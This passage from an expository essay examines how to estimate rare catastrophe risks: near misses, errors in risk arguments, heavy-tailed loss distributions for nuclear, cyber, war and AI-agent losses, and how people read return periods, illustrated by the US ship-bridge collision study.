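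The paper presents two other findings as independent of the inputs. One is that about one in 40 simulated histories ends in catastrophe within the first year, whether crises are rare or frequent. But each scenario has only 40 histories, so 1 in 40 is the smallest result above zero the simulation could produce. The model's rates imply chances of catastrophe in the first year ranging from 1% to 10%.

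The other is that catastrophe is eventually certain unless the crisis rate falls to exactly zero. This is true if the rate is constant, but if it falls quickly enough, catastrophe is not certain even if the rate never reaches zero. If the yearly risk started at 1/30 and halved every 20 years, the expected number of catastrophes over all future time would be 0.96, and the chance of there never being one would be 38%.

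### Does a near miss show danger or working safeguards?

A near miss shows that some safeguards failed and that at least one held. Hellman emphasizes the failures. He compares each year to a coin toss that could end in war, and argues that a coin that teeters on its edge before landing safely is more worrying than one that falls flat at once. An optimist could reply that dozens of false alarms without a war show how well people and procedures catch mistakes. Baum and colleagues cite historians who disagree about how close past incidents came to nuclear war. Lewis and colleagues argue that many came quite close, while Tertrais argues that none since 1945 did.

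Simply counting near misses cannot settle the question. Suppose that there have been *n* similar near misses in *T* years, none of which led to war, and that the forecaster has no other evidence about the final safeguard. The rate of near misses is n/T. Under a uniform prior, the mean probability that the safeguard fails is 1/(n + 2). The estimated rate of war is therefore

n/T × 1/(n + 2).

For 81 years, this gives 1 in 243 per year after one near miss, 1 in 97 after ten and 1 in 84 after 60. As the number of near misses grows, the estimate approaches 1 in 81, the figure that the uniform prior gave from the quiet years alone. Each additional near miss makes incidents look more common but also makes the safeguard look more reliable, and the two effects nearly cancel. Similarly, in the model by Barrett and colleagues, assuming fewer false alarms reduced the estimated risk of war by less than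 might be expected, because fewer alarms also meant less evidence that officers would stop a false alarm from leading to war.

Near misses are more informative when investigators can establish why the accident did not happen. An alarm stopped by a routine check, with two more checks behind it, is evidence that the system works, but if only one person's unplanned decision prevented a launch, the outcome depended on luck. Accounts of nuclear incidents often conflict. For example, a crew member said that the captain of a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo, but according to another account the submarine was never close to firing.

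Hellman suggests a probability of about 25% that the torpedo would have been used, partly because one of the two officers involved wanted to use it. This evidence is very weak, because two officers are too small a sample to give a percentage, and only one account supports the claim that one of them wanted to use it. Bennett, in a chapter on case studies of nuclear risk, thinks close calls can help set a lower bound on the danger, since some have probably never become public, but cannot give precise estimates. Even a lower bound requires judging how close each call was.

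### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Even a careful fault tree can omit a path to the accident or contain an arithmetical error. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument behind the estimate is sound. A risk report gives only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if its argument is sound. The overall probability is

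P(X) = P(X | A)·P(A) + P(X | not A)·P(not A).

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million. This accounts for almost all of the total risk, which is just over one in a million, or about a thousand times the report's figure.

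One in 1,000 may be too low an estimate of the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Not all such errors would change a risk report's conclusion. Ord and colleagues recommend judging a report by asking separately whether its theory is adequate, whether its model applies that theory properly, and whether the calculations are right. A second, independent argument for the same conclusion also reduces the danger, because both arguments would have to be flawed.

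The probability of a catastrophe if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate, and it affects the answer just as much. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the idea to fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could destroy the Earth. It suggests that the official safety assessment has a one in ten or one in 100 chance of containing an error, and says that this chance mostly determines the upper limit on the risk. That limit can be far above the best estimate, because most errors in a safety report don't mean that the machine is dangerous. A one in 100 chance of an error would mean a one in 100 risk of catastrophe only if every possible error meant that the collider would destroy the Earth.

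Correcting for the chance that an estimate is wrong matters most when the estimated probability is very small. If a fault tree gives a core damage frequency of one in a million per year, a 1% chance that it omits a path with a frequency of one in 1,000 per year raises the estimate to 11 in a million. The correction is much smaller for a forecast that puts nuclear war at 1% per year, where a 10% chance that the true figure is 3% raises the estimate only to 1.2%.

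### Forecasts against outcomes

The Space Shuttle is a rare case in which two very different forecasts can be compared with an actual accident record. After the Challenger accident in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that NASA's managers had put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers had put it nearer to 1 in 100. The programme lost Challenger on its 25th flight and Columbia in 2003. It ended in 2011 after 135 flights, a loss rate of one in 68.

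The chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million at the managers' rate and 39% at the engineers' rate. The record therefore refutes the managers' figure, but it can't confirm that the engineers' figure was exact, because the 95% confidence interval for the loss rate runs from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19 flights.

Challenger alone was enough to discredit the lower figure. Suppose that before the first flight someone had been 99% sure that the managers were right and 1% sure that the engineers were. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights was 0.025% at the managers' rate and 22% at the engineers'. After a loss within 25 flights, they should have been about 90% sure that the engineers were right. However, people examined these forecasts because a Shuttle had crashed. Optimistic forecasts for machines that never crashed get less attention, so we can't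 use famous failures to estimate how often such forecasts are wrong.

The reactor record is harder to interpret. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* reports that fault trees for most light-water reactors, the most common type, gave core damage frequencies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. At the higher frequency, the 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years up to 2012 would have produced 1 to 1.5 accidents on average, and the chance of having three or more accidents, as the world did, would be between 8% and 19%. At the lower frequency, that chance would be at most about 1 in 2,000.

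The record is therefore hard to reconcile with the lower figure as an average for all reactors, but it is compatible with the higher one. It is also weak evidence about any particular plant, since a modern one may be much safer than the average. The figures are for light-water reactors, and Chernobyl was not one. Fukushima counts as one accident here because a single tsunami disabled all three reactors. According to the paper, the usual fault trees cover only one reactor at a time, so they leave out this kind of shared failure.

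A record without accidents takes a very long time to confirm a low rate. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that core damage happens less than once in 100,000 reactor-years would take 300,000 reactor-years without core damage. 400 operating reactors would need 750 years to accumulate that many. For nuclear war, the 81 years without one since 1945 favour a rate of 0.1% per year over one of 1% by only about two to one, and another decade without a war would barely change this. A war next year would favour 1% over 0.1% by about ten to one, but a wide range of rates would still be possible.

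Forecasters can test the earlier steps of a fault tree much sooner. They can refute a wrong prediction of 100 low-level false alarms a year within months, and a wrong prediction of two serious alarms a year within a few years. The final decision to launch would remain untested, but the forecast would start from a measured rate. Outsiders cannot run this test on American missile warnings, because the false-alarm counts that Barrett and colleagues used end in 1983, and as of 2013 the American warning command had released none since the mid-1980s.

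## How long is the wait for an accident larger than any on record?

A forecaster can estimate the wait for an unprecedented loss by counting smaller accidents and measuring how quickly they become rarer with size. Suppose warehouse fires costing at least $10 million happen a fifth as often as those costing at least $1 million. If the same ratio holds at every size, fires costing at least $100 million happen a fifth as often as those costing at least $10 million, even if none has happened yet. But the record contains no accidents that large, so the forecaster can't use it to check whether the ratio still holds there.

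### The Pareto distribution

When each tenfold increase in size divides the frequency by the same factor, severity follows a *Pareto distribution*. If *u* is the smallest size counted, the share of accidents larger than *x* is

P(X > x) = (u/x)ᵃ,

where *a* is the *tail exponent*. The lower the exponent, the heavier the tail. If accidents of at least size *u* happen at a rate λ, the return period for accidents of at least size *x* is

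(1/λ)·(x/u)ᵃ.

For example, suppose that warehouse fires costing at least $1 million happen once every two years, and that the exponent is 0.7.

| Size of fire | Return period | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million or more | 2 years | 1.4 years |
| $10 million or more | 10 years | 7 years |
| $100 million or more | 50 years | 35 years |

A fire a hundred times larger is only 25 times rarer, because 100^0.7 is about 25. With an exponent of 1 its return period would be 200 years, and with 1.5 it would be 2,000 years. With the exponent of 0.7, a 30-year record would have a 55% chance of containing no fire of $100 million or more.

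The exponent also determines whether the mean loss is finite. Losses in each tenfold band are 10ᵃ times rarer than those in the band below but ten times larger, so they add 10^(1 − *a*) times as much to the mean. If *a* is above 1, these contributions shrink from band to band and the mean is *a*·*u*/(*a* − 1). If *a* is 1 or less, they don't shrink and the mean is infinite, as a mean waiting time can also be.

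Exponents below 1 are common among catastrophes. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, list estimates from many fields, including these:

| Kind of loss | Tail exponent | How many times rarer a loss 100 times larger is |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power accidents | 0.6–0.7 | 16–25 |
| Cyber losses | 0.6–0.7 | 16–25 |
| Cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta | 0.85 | 50 |
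| Banks' losses from fraud, errors and failed systems | 0.7–1.2 | 25–250 |
| Earthquake losses | 0.6–1.5 | 16–1,000 |

### The cost of nuclear accidents

Wheatley and colleagues, who estimated that there is about one costly nuclear accident a year, also studied how large these accidents are. Their 2015 preprint covers 174 accidents between 1946 and 2014 at reactors, mines, fuel plants and other nuclear energy sites. For each accident, they added up the costs of damage, clean-up, evacuation, lost output, fines and legal claims, and counted each death as $6 million.

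Among accidents costing at least $20 million, the median cost fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but the tail became much heavier, with an exponent of about 0.55. The 2011 Fukushima accident alone accounts for nearly 60% of losses in the database. The largest accidents cost more than that exponent predicts, so the researchers also tried an exponent of 0.4 for losses above $1.1 billion. They concluded that there was a 50% chance of a loss as large as Fukushima's within 50 years, one as large as Chernobyl's within 27 years and one as large as Three Mile Island's within ten. Dividing ln 2 by each period gives the yearly rate.

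| Loss at least as large as | Estimated cost | 50% chance within | Rate per year | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima, 2011 | $166 billion | 50 years | 1.4% | 72 years |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | $32 billion | 27 years | 2.6% | 39 years |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | $2.8 billion | 10 years | 6.9% | 14 years |

Fukushima cost 60 times as much as Three Mile Island, but the model makes a loss that large only five times rarer.

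The 50-year figure comes from the most pessimistic of six versions of the model, each combining one of three accident rates with one of two tails for the loss distribution. Across the six, the yearly chance of losses reaching Fukushima's level ranges from 0.54% to 1.3%, which puts the median wait between 53 and 128 years. The researchers warned of "tremendous estimation uncertainty".

Later versions of the estimate give a range. In *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016) use a larger database of 216 events, 104 of which cost at least $20 million. They estimate that the chance of a loss like Fukushima's reaches 50% after 60 to 150 years, a rate of 0.5% to 1.2% per year. The full study, published in 2017, gives the same range, and 10 to 20 years for a loss like Three Mile Island's. In *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy*,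 a summary for Scientists for Global Responsibility, they explain that the range runs from "moderately conservative to optimistic" assumptions.

The University of Sussex press release *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say* (Hakner, 2016) describes disasters on this scale as "more likely than not once or twice per century". The published range gives a 37% to 69% chance of at least one per century, so even one is more likely than not only towards the pessimistic end. The chance of two or more is at most 32%.

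The press release also lists revised costs, which rose from $32 billion to $259 billion for Chernobyl and from $2.8 billion to $11 billion for Three Mile Island. With Chernobyl's new figure, two accidents at least as costly as Fukushima happened between 1980 and 2014, when a rate of 1.2% per year would have produced 0.4 on average. This may mean that the model is too optimistic, but Fukushima's cost became the threshold only because the accident had happened. The eightfold revision to Chernobyl's cost, the second-largest in the original database, also shows how uncertain the costs are.

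According to Wheatley and colleagues, some nuclear specialists defend their lower estimates by saying that fault trees for reactors often cover only normal operation or failures that start inside the plant, so a gap between their results and the accident record does not discredit the method. If so, those results are not estimates of the total risk. The American industry's blog, NEI Nuclear Notes (2011), had criticised an earlier article by Sovacool for ignoring how few accidents there had been. But when accident costs have a heavy tail, a few accidents can still have a very high total cost.

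In *How safe is nuclear power?*, Rose and Sweeting (2016) also concluded that severe accidents were more likely than expected, although they relied partly on Sovacool's data. Sornette has since worked on larger databases that include near misses, such as the one of 1,250 events described in *The ETH Zurich Curated Nuclear Events Database* (Kröger and Sornette, 2021). In *Comprehensive empirical assessment of nuclear power risks*, Ayoub and Sornette (2022) attribute 95% of the risk to external factors. They calculate that new designs addressing these factors could reduce accidents on Fukushima's scale to about one every 300 years worldwide.

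Too little time has passed since 2015 to test the forecasts. Even at the preprint's rates, there was an 86% chance of going 11 years without a loss like Fukushima's, and a 47% chance of going that long without one like Three Mile Island's.

### Cyber catastrophes

In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to cyberattacks and software failures that harm many organisations at once. They used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 such events. They measured each event by the number of organisations that claimed, adjusted for the number of claims in each year's data, because claims do not show the full economic loss.

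They found that each tenfold increase in size makes an event 5 to 7 times rarer. The tail exponent is the base-10 logarithm of that factor, so it lies between 0.70 and 0.85. Their best fit is 0.74, which they report as 1.74 because the exponent of the probability density is one higher than that of the tail. The mean loss is infinite for any tail exponent in this range.

The largest event in their data was the 2023 attack on users of MOVEit, a file-transfer program. They expect an event of that size every 4.2 years on average, one ten times larger every 28 years, and one a hundred times larger every 206 years. The 206-year figure is imprecise. It is the average return period across 10,000 resampled versions of the data, with a standard deviation of 621 years, so a few very long return periods pull it up. Multiplying 4.2 years by 100^0.74 gives 127 years. Averaging the yearly rates instead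 of the return periods, which is the right method for estimating next year's risk, would also give a figure below 206 years.

They value the MOVEit attack at $2 billion, so they put the loss from an event a hundred times larger at $200 billion. They find this reassuring because the world has had two natural disasters that costly in the past 20 years. But with an exponent of 0.74, each tenfold band of losses adds 1.8 times as much to the expected loss as the band below it. Stopping at $200 billion therefore leaves out most of the expected loss unless something prevents larger events.

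The model also fits older events poorly. A catalogue of cyber catastrophes lists nine events in the 28 years to 2026 that were at least ten times as costly as MOVEit. The model predicts about one, and if it were right, the chance of nine or more would be about one in a million. Henderson and colleagues reply that 82% of the catalogue's losses date from 1998 to 2004, and that only one event since 2005 cost more than ten times as much as the most expensive recent one. The danger may have fallen since then, or the number of victims may be a poor guide to cost.

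### Why the average of past losses is usually too low

Suppose that 999 accidents in 1,000 cost $1 million and one costs $10 billion. The true mean is $11 million. A record of 50 accidents has a 95% chance of containing no $10 billion accident, in which case its average is $1 million. In the other 5% of cases, the average is at least $200 million. Averaged over all possible records, the errors cancel out, but most forecasters will have a record whose average is far too low.

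Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, measured this effect for 565 wars and other episodes of mass violence since the year 1, each with more than 3,000 deaths. Conflicts with at least 500,000 deaths came 24 years apart on average, those with at least 5 million came 93 years apart, and those with at least 50 million came 346 years apart. Conflicts become nearly four times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths, which implies an exponent just under 0.6. Fitting a curve directly to the death tolls gives 0.63 to 0.67. An exponent below 1 would make the mean death toll infinite if the size of the world's population did not limit it.

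To take account of this limit, they replaced each death toll *Y* with

L − H·ln((H − Y)/(H − L)),

where *L* is the smallest toll counted and *H* is the world population, then 7.2 billion. This hardly changes ordinary wars but stretches the scale near the limit, so that a war that killed everyone would be infinitely large. They fitted a Pareto-type tail to the stretched figures, converted it back into deaths and calculated the mean.

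They scaled past deaths up to today's population. For conflicts with more than 145,000 scaled deaths, the recorded average is 17.7 million deaths, and they estimate the true mean at 36.9 million, about twice as high. With other thresholds, the estimate is 1.85 to 2.88 times the recorded average. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), a book with a chapter on the same research, recommends relying on the tail exponent because it is less noisy than the observed mean.

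However, this estimate of the true mean is an extrapolation. The deadliest conflict in the data killed 19% of the world's population, and the fitted curve implies that more than half of the true mean comes from wars that would kill a larger share. The cap is at least well defined, and raising it to 9 billion people increases the mean by only 9%.

Nobody knows where to cap the possible loss from a nuclear accident. With an exponent of 0.55, the formula that Wheatley and colleagues use gives a mean loss of $1.4 billion per accident if the cap is Fukushima's loss, $4 billion if it is ten times that, and $11 billion if it is a hundred times. They suggest that an accident that made New York or Zurich uninhabitable could cost tens of trillions of dollars, at least 60 times as much as Fukushima. Chen and Wang warn that imposing a cap can give misleading results, even though the amount of money in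 the world is finite. A forecaster who reports a mean loss should therefore always state the cap.

### The case against extrapolating

The argument for extrapolating from small accidents to large ones is that they often have the same causes. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* makes this argument about nuclear accidents, on the grounds that a single power law fits losses of very different sizes. If small and large accidents both begin with a failed pump and poor training, the small ones are evidence about the large ones.

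But a single curve can also combine accidents with different causes. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) examines how battle deaths change from one year of a war to the next. Civil wars tend to become less intense once they are very large, while wars between states have a persistent risk of escalating. The paper reports a tail exponent of 0.53 for interstate wars from 1823 to 2003. Using that exponent for civil wars would overstate the risk of enormous ones.

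Different causes can also make the largest accidents *more* common than the small ones suggest. The four largest radiation releases from nuclear sites cluster well above the curve that fits the others. Wheatley and colleagues suspect that accidents become uncontrollable beyond a certain point, and call such outliers "dragon kings". *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) reaches the same conclusion from radiation and cost data together. The evidence from costs alone is weaker, since Wheatley and colleagues tested the three costliest accidents since 1980 and got a p-value of about 0.1.

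Even when the Pareto distribution is correct, a small sample can leave the return period very uncertain. In the warehouse example, 30 years would produce about 15 fires of $1 million or more. If the best estimate of the exponent from those fires were 0.7, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.39 to 1.10. The return period for a $100 million fire could then be anywhere from 12 to 310 years, even if the forecaster knew exactly how often smaller fires happen.

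The choice of curve matters even more. Wheatley and colleagues also fitted a *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve, to accidents from the whole period. The lognormal fit the largest losses well, but its tail eventually falls faster than any Pareto tail. The table combines each curve with Wheatley and colleagues' highest accident rate, about 1.2 a year.

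| Curve | Return period for Fukushima's loss | Return period for ten times that loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto, exponent 0.4 above $1.1 billion | 75 years | 190 years |
| Pareto, exponent 0.55 throughout | 120 years | 440 years |
| Lognormal | 520 years | 11,000 years |

The longest return period is seven times the shortest for a loss that has already happened, and nearly 60 times the shortest for a loss ten times larger. Henderson and colleagues had the same difficulty with cyber losses. A lognormal curve and a power law with a cutoff both fitted slightly, but not significantly, better than the pure power law. They used the pure power law because they wanted a worst case, so their figure of 206 years is not a best estimate.

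Changes in technology can make even a large record misleading. Before 1980, the frequency of nuclear losses fell exponentially with their size, and a forecaster who extrapolated that pattern would have considered a loss like Fukushima's practically impossible. The current estimates could instead overstate the risk, because they assume 388 mostly older reactors and no safety improvements since Fukushima. People can also react while a disaster is still spreading, as companies did during the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 when they shut down their computers to avoid infection.

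Despite these objections, forecasters should allow for accidents larger than any on record, because treating the largest past accident as the largest possible one would give every greater loss a probability of zero. They can reasonably extrapolate to losses a few times larger than the record, and should show the results from several curves. At a hundred times the record, the answer depends mostly on the choice of curve.

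### What insurers say about AI losses

Insurers face the same problem with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the number of harmful incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025, but reports signs that the tail is getting heavier. Incidents have ranged from an airline chatbot inventing a refund policy in 2022 to deaths over which families were suing AI companies by 2025. The lead author works for a company that insures AI, and the co-authors, not all of whom endorse every claim, include staff of the insurers QBE and Generali and the broker Aon.

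Growing use could explain part of this trend. Incidents in their index roughly doubled each year, so 2025 had about four times as many as 2023. With a constant exponent of 0.7, that increase alone would make the largest loss in a typical year about seven times larger.

Trout and colleagues' stronger argument is that many losses could happen at once. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a single defect could harm thousands of insured businesses. Insurers can learn little about such a failure from records of incidents at individual businesses. They also argue that loss records go out of date too quickly, because the length of the tasks that agents can complete doubles about every four months. They recommend that insurers test the systems directly and model catastrophe scenarios. They expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes costing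 less than $50 billion and almost none above that.

They also write that by the 1970s insurers were already pricing nuclear insurance with remarkable accuracy, despite having very little data. But insurers limit how much they will pay for any one accident, so they can price a policy without knowing how often losses go far beyond that limit.

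## How do readers understand "once in 50 years", percentages and ranges?

In March 2025, engineers at Johns Hopkins University estimated how often large ships would hit major American bridges. They estimated "once every 17 years" for the Huey P. Long Bridge near New Orleans and once every 22 years for the San Francisco-Oakland Bay Bridge. They had started work after the container ship *Dali* lost power in March 2024 and struck a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. The bridge collapsed, killing six construction workers. The estimates are return periods, but some journalists reported them as deadlines or forecasts of collapse.

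### The bridge study

Michael Shields, who led the study, told the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2025) that it has three parts: the number of large ships that pass under each bridge, the chance that a ship goes off course, and the chance that a stray ship hits the bridge. The traffic data are good, because ships in American waters report their position to the Coast Guard every minute and the team had 16 years of reports. The evidence on how often ships go off course is much weaker, because Coast Guard records leave out many incidents that ended harmlessly. The team therefore used a standard rate from AASHTO, the association of state highway officials that writes American bridge standards.

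The team published a fuller version in April 2026. Jimenez, Chakroborty and colleagues (2026), in *There's No Such Thing as Free Shipping*, count ships at least 150 metres long and calculate

collisions per year = N × PA × PG × PF.

Here N is the number of passages per year, and PA is the chance that a ship goes off course, which they set at 0.6 per 10,000 passages. PG is the chance that a stray ship's path crosses a pier. They assume that the positions of stray ships follow a bell curve centered on the middle of the channel, with a standard deviation equal to the ship's length. PF lowers the result to account for barriers that would stop a ship before it reached the pier.

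Ocean-going ships passed under the Key Bridge 3,775 times in 2023, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Safeguarding Bridges from Vessel Strikes* (2025). With that much traffic, the standard rate implies that one ship would go off course every 4.4 years. The 2026 study's estimate is one collision every 33 years, so about one stray ship in seven would hit a pier.

An error in the borrowed rate would change every result by the same factor. Jimenez and colleagues cite research that found barges in Florida went off course at about half the rate assumed in the standard. If the same were true of ships, all the return periods would double. But the study leaves out currents and bends in the channel, which make accidents more likely, and the more distant piers. Including every pier would raise the Key Bridge's rate by 15%.

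This table compares the 2025 figures listed by The Baltimore Banner (2025) with the 2026 version and uses the constant-rate model to convert both into probabilities.

| Bridge | 2025 return period | Chance of a collision in 1 year | Chance in 10 years | 2026 return period | Chance in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huey P. Long | 17 years | 5.7% | 44% | 16–17 years | 44–46% |
| San Francisco-Oakland Bay | 22 years | 4.4% | 37% | 46–66 years | 14–20% |
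| Francis Scott Key | 48 years | 2.1% | 19% | 33 years | 26% |
| Chesapeake Bay | 86 years | 1.2% | 11% | 43–56 years | 16–21% |

The 2026 ranges depend on whether the fenders and artificial islands around a pier count as part of the target. For the Huey P. Long Bridge, "once every 17 years" means a 44% chance of a collision within ten years and a 37% chance of no collision in 17 years.

The estimated collision rate for the San Francisco bridge fell by more than half between the two versions, from one every 22 years to one every 46, but the bridge's record fits the older figure better. NTSB's *Allision of Hong Kong-Registered Containership M/V Cosco Busan With the Delta Tower* describes how the 901-foot ship hit the fendering of one tower in 2007, and Schuler (2013) reports that a 752-foot tanker hit the fendering of another in January 2013. The chance of two or more collisions in the 20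 years from 2005 to 2024 is 23% at the older rate but only 7% at the newer one. This is weak evidence because it singles out a bridge that ships had already hit twice.

Jimenez and colleagues expect a collision "once every 2.3 years" across the 54 bridges most at risk. They divided one by 0.435, the probability of at least one collision in a year. But their rates add up to about 0.57 per year, which gives a return period of 1.8 years. They consider their figure consistent with history because ships and barges brought down 17 American bridges between 1960 and 2011, which they give as one every 2.4 years. But 17 collapses in 51 years is one every three years. They also compare collapses caused by vessels of any size with collisions involving large ships, and most of those collisions would not cause a collapse.

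### How collisions became collapses

"We only looked at the probability of collision, not collapse," Shields told ASCE. Some reports missed this distinction. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Major bridges at high risk of a ship collision* (2025) described the ranking as the probability of a strike hard enough to cause catastrophic damage or a collapse. A summary of WYPR's *Many bridges across the U.S. face the same risks* (2025) went further, saying that some of the country's busiest bridges "could collapse within the next few decades". Reports of past accidents were also inconsistent. The Inquirer counted a dozen or more collisions in 50 years and noted that not all were devastating, whereas The Baltimore Banner wrote that ships had knocked down roughly a dozen bridges.

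A bridge's risk of collision can differ greatly from its risk of collapse. The NTSB calculated the Key Bridge's risk of collapse by multiplying the collision rate by the probability that a collision would bring the bridge down, which gave 0.0029 per year, or one collapse every 342 years. That is almost 30 times AASHTO's limit for critical bridges, which is 1 in 10,000 per year, but only a tenth of the 2026 collision rate. Over ten years, the chance of a collapse was about 3% and the chance of a collision was 26%.

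The proportion of collisions that cause a collapse also varies from bridge to bridge, so the bridges hit most often are not necessarily the most likely to collapse. The Hale Boggs Bridge in Louisiana has the second-highest collision rate in the 2026 study, about one every 26 years. Yet its owner calculated that its risk of collapse is below the AASHTO limit, according to the NTSB's *Summary of Bridge Owner Responses*, last updated in November 2025. Even under the looser limit for ordinary bridges, a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapse per year, that would mean fewer than one collision in 38 brings it down. The Huey P. Long Bridge is over its limit. The NTSB did not check the owners' calculations.

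A collision can be serious even if the bridge doesn't collapse. Repairing the fendering in San Francisco after the 2013 accident cost about $1.4 million. In November 2026 a cargo ship hit a bridge over the Delaware River, and The Maritime Executive's *Bulker Hits Bridge Near Philadelphia* (2026) reported that the bridge had to close for inspections during the rush hour.

### Was the Key Bridge due to be hit?

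The Key Bridge fell 47 years and three days after it opened, and the 2025 study gave it a return period of 48 years. The Inquirer described the bridge as "due for a likely ship strike within 48 years". Scripps News wrote that the calculations had predicted a strike "within the first 48 years of its existence".

The study made no such prediction. A return period of 48 years means a 63% chance of at least one collision in any 48-year period, whether or not that period starts when the bridge opens. The team also based its rate on recent traffic. According to the Inquirer, the *Dali* was about ten times larger than most ocean-going freighters of 1977, so the rate cannot simply be applied to the bridge's early decades.

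The close match between 47 and 48 years is a coincidence. Even if the rate had been exactly 1 in 48 per year throughout, the first collision had only a 3% chance of coming between the 46th and the 50th year. A year later, the team revised the return period to 33 years. A first collision after 47 years is about equally likely with a return period of 48 or 33 years, and still a quarter as likely with one of 480 years.

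A ship had already hit the bridge in 1980. According to the NTSB, the 390-foot container ship *Blue Nagoya* lost its steering and ran into the same pier that the *Dali* later destroyed. The fendering stopped the ship, and the pier's columns had only minor damage. The study would not have counted the *Blue Nagoya* because it was shorter than 150 metres.

More importantly, the researchers studied the Key Bridge because a ship had knocked it down, so that collision can't count as a successful forecast. A fairer test would fix the list of bridges now and count future collisions with large ships at all of them. At the 2026 rates, the 53 bridges other than the Key Bridge should have about 2.7 such collisions in five years. The probability of having none in that time, at those rates, is only 7%, so five years without a collision would suggest that the rates are too high.

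### Return periods and yearly percentages

Experts have long suspected that the public misreads return periods. In EARTH Magazine's *The '100-year flood' fallacy*, the hydrologist Richard Vogel says return periods give many people a false sense of security, partly because people mistake an average for a fixed interval. GFDRR's *A 100-year flood does not only happen once every 100 years* calls them "widely misunderstood" and offers a tool for converting them into probabilities. Experiments support part of these opinions.

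The American Meteorological Society's *With Floods or Baseball, It's a Game of Percentages* discusses two experiments by Margaret Grounds, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn of the University of Washington. The researchers described a flood risk to some participants as a return period and to others as a probability. They varied whether a flood had happened recently, and asked participants to rate how likely a flood was and how concerned they felt. In both experiments, people who saw a return period thought a flood was less likely just after one had happened and more likely after a period without one, as if the next flood were due. People who saw a probability tended to make the opposite error and expect more flooding after a recent flood.

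If the stated rate is right and constant, neither group should have changed its estimate. But the second error is easier to defend, because someone who doubts the official figure can reasonably treat a recent flood as evidence that the true rate is higher. A reader who thinks a flood is due after a quiet spell is raising the estimate when the evidence, if anything, supports lowering it, unless the hazard builds up over time.

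Bell and Tobin (2007), in *Efficient and effective?*, surveyed residents of New Braunfels, a flood-prone town in Texas, to compare four descriptions of the same flood: a "100-year flood", a 1% chance in any year, a 26% chance in 30 years, and a map. They found a gap between how well residents understood the uncertainty and how much they felt they needed protection. A description can therefore do well on one measure and badly on the other, so it is hard to name a single best format.

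Giving both formats does not prevent misleading wording either. In July 2026, the Mackinac Bridge Authority's *Report confirms Mackinac Bridge below threshold risk of collapse* gave the risk of a ship bringing down a major Michigan bridge as 0.000097 per year, "approximately 10,350 years". The review it quoted described this as "comfortably" within the limit of 0.0001. The risk is only 3% below the limit, a margin far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate, but this is hard to notice when the return period is longer than recorded history.

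### One year or thirty

A percentage also looks different when it covers a longer period. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978) tested this in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*. They told one group that a car trip ends in a fatal accident about once in 3.5 million trips and in a disabling injury about once in 100,000. They told another group the chances over 50 years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, which are 1% for death and 33% for at least one disabling injury. The risks are the same, but the responses were not:

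| | Risk per trip | Risk over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Said they would use seat belts more | 10% | 39% |
| Favoured compulsory protection in cars | 54% | 78% |

These answers are stated intentions, which people may not act on.

Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006) found a similar effect for floods in *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication*. Participants who were given the risk for a long period, such as 30 years, perceived more danger than those who were given the risk for one year. In *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020) tested whether the effect lasts when people decide repeatedly and see the result each time. Across six experiments with real payments, stating the probability for a longer period made people more willing to protect themselves, and experience did not remove the effect. But people who were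 given the probability for a very long period paid less attention to how large it was.

These studies cover quite different probabilities. A risk of one in 3.5 million is easy to dismiss as zero, unlike a 1% lifetime risk. The Huey P. Long Bridge already has a yearly collision risk of almost 6%, so the seat-belt results don't show how much more seriously people would take 44% over ten years. The experiments also measure whether people worry more, not whether they understand the risk better. Someone who already overestimates a risk could overestimate it even more after reading a 30-year figure.

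A longer period can also make the danger seem further away. In *Communicating Likelihoods and Probabilities in Forecasts of Volcanic Eruptions*, Doyle, McClure and colleagues (2014) asked people about such forecasts. When a forecast covered the next few days, people thought an eruption less likely today than at the end of the period. Under the constant-rate model, the first eruption is slightly *more* likely to come today than on any later day. Scientists made this error about as much as everyone else. Earlier research had found the same pattern for ten-year forecasts, although it was weaker when the forecast said "within the next" ten years instead of "in the next". A reader of a 30-year forecast may therefore be more worried than a reader of a one-year forecast and still see no reason to act this year.

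### "Could" and "as early as"

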